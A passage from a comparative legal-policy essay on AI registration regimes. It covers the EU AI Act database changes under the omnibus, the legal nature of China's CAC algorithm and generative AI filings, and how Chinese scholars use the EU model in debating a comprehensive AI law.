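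The Parliament and the Council both refused to abolish registration, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026) by ECNL, a civil society group that also contributed to EDRi's joint analysis. But the final law deleted points 7 and 9 from the short form in Annex VIII, Section B. In the original wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, point 7 required providers to summarise briefly why they considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 required them to list the member states where it was available.

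The entry for the CV-formatting software will still name the company and the product, describe the product's purpose, and state whether it is on the market. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* also keeps point 6, which requires the provider to identify the condition it relies on. ECNL's complaint that the database loses the justification for an exemption is therefore slightly too strong. Readers will see that the provider claims a "narrow procedural task", but not why it thinks the claim is true.

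The missing explanation matters most to outsiders. Suppose a Spanish trade union suspects that the software also ranks applicants. Under the 2024 text, it could have compared the provider's explanation with the sales brochure and checked whether the product was available in Spain. Now it has only the stated purpose and the name of the exemption condition, and must find out some other way whether the product is available there. A regulator can still demand the full assessment, but it also loses an easy way to search for exempted systems in its own country.

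The summaries might have been bland. Companies have said very little about their algorithms in China's register, and European companies could do the same. But a company can later be held to even a bland public statement. The case for deleting the summaries is weak, because the provider has to write the full assessment anyway and summarizing it would take a few minutes. If the whole registration costs about €100, these two items can account for only part of that.

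The EU outcome still compares well with China's on this point, because a provider that opts out will at least have to state under its own name that its system is not high-risk. A Chinese company that decides its service cannot influence public opinion does not file, and the CAC's lists contain no record of that decision.

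## How Chinese scholars use the EU model in arguing about an AI law

Chinese scholars disagree about whether a filing is a simple record, an official act or a licence under another name, so a company whose filing the CAC rejects is in an uncertain legal position. Scholars also debate whether China needs a comprehensive AI law, and they constantly refer to the EU when they do. Such a law could settle the legal status of a filing.

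### Is a filing a licence?

Liu Tianlong, then a master's student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, sorted the competing views into four theories.

| Theory | What the regulator does when it accepts a filing |
|---|---|
| Licence | Gives permission to enter the market |
| Confirmation | Officially recognises that the provider has met the requirements, so that users and others can rely on it |
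| Notification | Receives information, which it must accept if the documents are in order; the provider remains responsible for any harm |
| Factual act | Collects and stores information, without directly changing anyone's rights |

Whether filing counts as a licence affects a company's rights under Chinese law. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, an authority that refuses a licence must give its reasons in writing and tell the applicant how to seek a review or sue. The law also bars central government departments from creating licences through their own rules, and the filing duty comes from departmental rules. If filing is a licence, a refused company could therefore argue that the CAC had no power to require one.

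The company has less protection under the other theories. If filing is a confirmation, the company could probably challenge a refusal, but without the special protections for licence applicants. If filing is a notification, its best argument is that its documents were complete and the regulator had to accept them. If filing is only a factual act, a court may not hear the case, because Chinese courts generally reject challenges to acts that have no real effect on a person's rights.

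Liu classifies filing as a factual act. He argues that a licence would create a barrier to a developing technology, and that filing cannot be a confirmation because officials check only the form of the documents. He finds the notification theory one-sided because filing also supports supervision by helping regulators trace how a company designed and tested its algorithm.

Liu's choice is hard to reconcile with the effect of a refusal on a developer, who then cannot list the app in any store that requires a filing number. It is also hard to reconcile with his own call for strict review and firm approval before launch.

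Whether filing in China amounts to notification or licensing may depend on the filing. The algorithm filing looks most like a notification, because the 2022 rules require the regulator to accept complete documents. The generative AI filing looks much more like a licence, because a model that fails the official tests cannot launch. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025), the Peking University legal scholars Ling Bin and Ma Runyi describe China's AI rules as a system of advance licensing for high-risk AI.

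Winning the argument about labels might not help a company much in court. Ling and Ma also write that Chinese courts tend to defer to regulators, particularly on AI, and mostly supplement the regulators' work by deciding disputes between private parties. The theory of filing may therefore matter more to people drafting a law than to a company suing under the current rules.

### Two plans for repairing the filing system

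Liu would decide which algorithms need a filing based on four factors: their level of risk, their importance to the public interest, how well the company can explain them, and whether it can check its own compliance. Some uses of generative AI, such as film-making, would need a licence, while everyday personal use of a chatbot would be exempt. He also proposes a list of information that must stay secret, disclosure levels that depend on risk, and a channel for public complaints.

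The first factor would bring China closer to the EU, because the duty to file would depend partly on how dangerous a particular use is. But Liu also suggests that companies could use algorithms they developed themselves without filing them, provided the companies can explain how the algorithms work. Large platforms presumably build most of their own algorithms, so this exemption could remove many of the register's most important entries.

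*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study in the journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, concentrates on the regulator's duties. It finds that filing authorities do not fully perform their role and that the rules for supervising filed algorithms are incomplete. Its main reforms are:

- **Acceptance and review:** authorities would have a confirmed duty to accept documents and review them procedurally, and would have to tell companies what to correct.
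- **Different standards:** the depth of review would depend on the type of filing, and the time allowed would be more flexible.
- **Later checks:** officials would inspect companies remotely or at random, publish the results of random checks, and watch companies with poor compliance records more closely.
- **Commitments:** a company with a good record could promise to meet the requirements in exchange for a simpler procedure.

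These reforms would help a refused company more than Liu's would. The company could correct its filing if it knew exactly what was missing, and it could enforce a clear duty to accept documents. The commitments are riskier. They would suit a shop's recommendation algorithm, but if they replaced the testing of large models, the generative AI filing would lose its main advantage over the EU's design.

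### The EU Act as a model

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, use the EU model most fully. In *人工智能立法*, they identify five problems with China's approach, compare each with the AI Act and propose a remedy.

| Problem in China | The EU's approach | Proposal for China |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear balance between safety and development | Pursues both, but favours safety | Favour development, above a firm minimum of safety |
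| No agreement on whether to have one law or many | One law for all sectors | A general law, with specific rules for each field |
| Many regulators with overlapping powers | EU and national authorities with separate roles | A national AI authority, working with sector and local regulators |
| Risk grades that are vague and differ by technology | Four tiers of risk | Grades that depend on the setting and change over time |
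| Rules that stop at China's border | Covers foreign companies that serve the EU market | Cover foreign activities that affect Chinese interests |

The first remedy amounts to a warning against copying the EU. Xu and Zhang argue that Europe buys much of its AI from foreign companies, so strict rules mainly protect its citizens from those companies' products. China, by contrast, has its own industry to develop and is trying to catch up with the United States. They also think China's domestic market is too small to make large foreign companies accept strict rules.

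Their proposed general law would affect filing directly, because it would absorb the main content of the three sets of departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. If the legislature put the filing duty into a national law, the objection that the CAC had created a licence without authority would no longer apply. Legislators could also specify whether an authority may refuse a complete filing and how a company can appeal.

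Xu and Zhang accept the EU's basic idea of grading AI by risk but find its tiers too rigid. They would treat self-driving cars as high-risk at first and lower the grade as the technology and roads improve. They also worry that the EU's ban on manipulative AI could cover ordinary recommendations on apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

The second worry seems exaggerated. *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, a guide for Chinese companies by Wang Zhipeng and Qu Guangyi (2026), explains that the ban covers only systems that seriously distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A feed that merely influences what people watch would not meet that test. The EU's tiers are not completely fixed either, since the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses. But Xu and Zhang are right that a list needs regular revision, and a regulator may be slow to remove a use that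 has become safer.

They are less consistent about foreign companies. They criticise the EU for applying its law beyond its borders, which they think damages international cooperation, but they recommend that China's law cover activities abroad that affect China's national interests, public interests or citizens' rights. That rule could reach at least as far as the EU's. They also recommend that China block foreign laws that interfere with its sovereignty.

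Xu and Zhang borrow the Act's general structure but do not propose a public database like the EU's, the part that would tell outsiders most about individual systems. They also do not propose replacing the public opinion test for filing, although grades based on the setting in which AI is used could eventually replace it. Wang and colleagues propose extending duties to the organisations that deploy AI, which would change the coverage of Chinese law more than Xu and Zhang's proposal would.

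### Selective borrowing and the two academic drafts

Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, wants a single AI law but treats foreign law as only one source for it. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (2024), she argues that the law should promote development, put people at its centre and draw on China's earlier internet legislation. She favours a law of "general principles", which would set a common framework and let legislators improve the system step by step.

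According to Xu and Zhang, Ding Xiaodong prefers to regulate particular fields and uses first and to consider a unified law later. Zhang Linghan's position falls between his and the EU's. She would pass a national law early, but it would settle less than the AI Act does.

Scholars have also written two complete drafts of an AI law, neither of which has legal force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, summarises both. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the drafting of one, the Model AI Law. Scholars at Zhang Linghan's university prepared the other.

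The Model AI Law would create a dedicated AI regulator, require a licence for high-risk activities and set separate duties for developers of foundation models (large models on which others build). Its first version, from 2023, would have required a licence for products and services on a "negative list" and only a filing for all others. Filing would then have covered far more than services that can influence the public.

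The duties for foundation models resemble the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office is a partial counterpart to a central regulator. The licence goes further than anything the AI Act requires of most high-risk systems. A European supplier of recruitment software can assess its own product and put it on sale, but it would have to wait for permission if the Chinese regulator placed the same software on the negative list.

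The scholars' draft takes a risk-based approach, with closer supervision of advanced AI and fuller rules on liability. It keeps the filing requirement for what it calls "critical AI" (关键人工智能). Article 53, which Liu quotes in full, gives a provider seven working days to file after the authority notifies it that its AI is critical. The authority then has 30 working days to accept the filing or ask for more documents.

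The article does not mention refusing a complete filing, so this procedure is closer to a notification than to a licence. The draft would also change who decides whether a company must file. At present, a provider first judges whether its own service can influence the public, whereas under the draft the authority would identify critical AI and tell the provider. A company could no longer stay out of the register by deciding that the duty did not apply, though the authority would need some other way of finding its system.

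This resembles the Commission's power to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, though the EU also requires providers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold. The liability rules draw less on the AI Act, which does not set out when victims can claim compensation.

Under Article 53, other AI products go through whatever filing procedures "laws and regulations" (法律法规) prescribe. This probably means the existing algorithm filing would continue. Read strictly, though, the phrase does not include departmental rules, on which the present system is based. A legislature adopting this wording would have to clarify whether companies like Meituan still needed to file.

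### The EU as a contrast

Ling and Ma use the EU mainly to show what is different about China. They call the EU "paternalistic" because it sets strict rules in advance to prevent harm, even when this discourages investment. They call the United States a "night watchman" because it relies on existing laws and mostly acts after harm has occurred. They call China and Britain "companions" to industry because their governments support companies and watch them closely, though China's is more intrusive.

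They base these labels on comparisons of the kind of rules, the regulators, the courts and the freedom of local governments to experiment. China writes separate rules for each technology and lets cities test policies before the national government adopts them. Beijing's rules on self-driving cars are one example. The EU has a single law that leaves its member states less room to experiment.

Ling and Ma say they do not want to rank the models, but they conclude that companion regulation is becoming an important path for the world and that countries with AI ambitions tend to prefer it. A reader could easily take that conclusion as an argument against copying the EU.

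The contrast is weaker for registration than for AI policy as a whole. If paternalism means preventing harm through strict control in advance, China's generative AI filing is more paternalistic than the EU database, because China requires official tests while nobody approves entries in the EU database. Ling and Ma partly concede this when they write that China uses EU-like methods for high-risk applications. Their labels fit better when the comparison includes subsidies and local experiments, which have little to do with filing.

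Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, question whether other countries will have to follow the EU. *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗？* examines the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules through the size of the EU market. A company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere, and may then press other governments to adopt them.

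Bradford's theory has five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must also regulate something that companies cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers. Finally, making a separate product for that market must be difficult or expensive for companies.

Su and Shen think the EU largely meets the first four conditions but may fail the last. Training a large model is expensive, which gives a developer a reason to sell the same one everywhere. But digital products are easy to copy and adapt, so a developer may be able to offer a separate version for Europe. They also say Europe's weakness in AI research and investment could make its rules less influential and cause its legislators to fall behind the technology.

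Su and Shen worked largely from earlier drafts of the AI Act, so some of their legal details are out of date. Their main argument does not depend on those details, and later evidence partly supports it. Wang and Qu advise Chinese companies to disable prohibited functions in their European versions or restrict them reliably by location, which would create the kind of separate product Su and Shen expected. But Wang and Qu also say that the risk management and documentation a company prepares for Europe can help it in other markets.

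Governments may copy the EU even when companies do not. Ling and Ma report that South Korea passed a comprehensive AI law in late 2024, which they classify as a move from companion regulation towards the EU's model. Su and Shen's doubts are therefore more convincing about companies' products than about legislation.

Su and Shen still want China to learn from the EU. They propose a basic AI law with common principles and duties, supported by stricter special laws for widely used systems. The special laws would use China's large market to help Chinese rules spread abroad, in a "Chinese version" of the Brussels effect. Xu and Zhang, by contrast, think China's market is not large enough for strict regulation to work that way. A Chinese Brussels effect would be impossible if foreign companies could afford to give up the Chinese market.

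### How Chinese writers read the EU's postponement

In their August 2026 guide, Wang and Qu give much the same reasons for the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules as the EU's legislators did, and they do not treat it as a retreat from regulation. They also note that legislators dropped the idea of starting the rules only when standards were ready, and chose fixed dates to make planning easier. They warn companies that the delay for high-risk systems does not apply to the whole Act.

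Wang and Qu advise providers to use the extra time to start early on data governance, risk management and technical documents, which take a long time to prepare. They write that companies may also plan their product versions around the exemption for older systems, as long as they have genuine and well-documented reasons.

Wang and Qu draw no lesson for China's law, but both sides of the Chinese debate could use the episode. Scholars who prefer separate rules could say that the EU promised too much at once and then had to wait for standards. Xu and Zhang warned in 2024 that a unified law might be out of date as soon as it appeared. Supporters of a comprehensive law could answer that the EU's bans and its rules for general-purpose models went ahead.

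The stronger lesson is that a general law of the kind Zhang Linghan proposes could establish powers, rights and a basis for filing before all the technical standards exist. Detailed requirements for every high-risk use should not apply until companies know how to meet them.

### Where China's legislation stands

China has been considering an AI law for more than three years. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft among the bills it was preparing to send to the national legislature. Xu and Zhang point out that the legislature's five-year plan, published that September, did not mention an AI law. The State Council listed the draft again in May 2024.

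According to a Legal 500 guide, the National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government had not published an official draft when the guide appeared. The work plans suggest, according to the guide, that a dedicated law is still under consideration.

Meanwhile, China has continued to add separate rules. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen safety supervision. It brings AI into a national law for the first time, according to Legal 500, but contains no detailed duties for companies, so it does not settle the legal nature of filing.

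Ethics review rules in force since March 2026 introduced some of the risk grading that scholars want from an AI law. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews most AI projects, but outside experts may have to review certain high-risk ones. These include systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a significant effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. Chinese regulators therefore still treat influence on public opinion as a measure of risk, even when they sort AI by danger.

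Enforcement has become more active too. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including services that had not completed a required filing, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints. More companies may therefore have reason to ask what legal status a filing has before the legislature settles the question.
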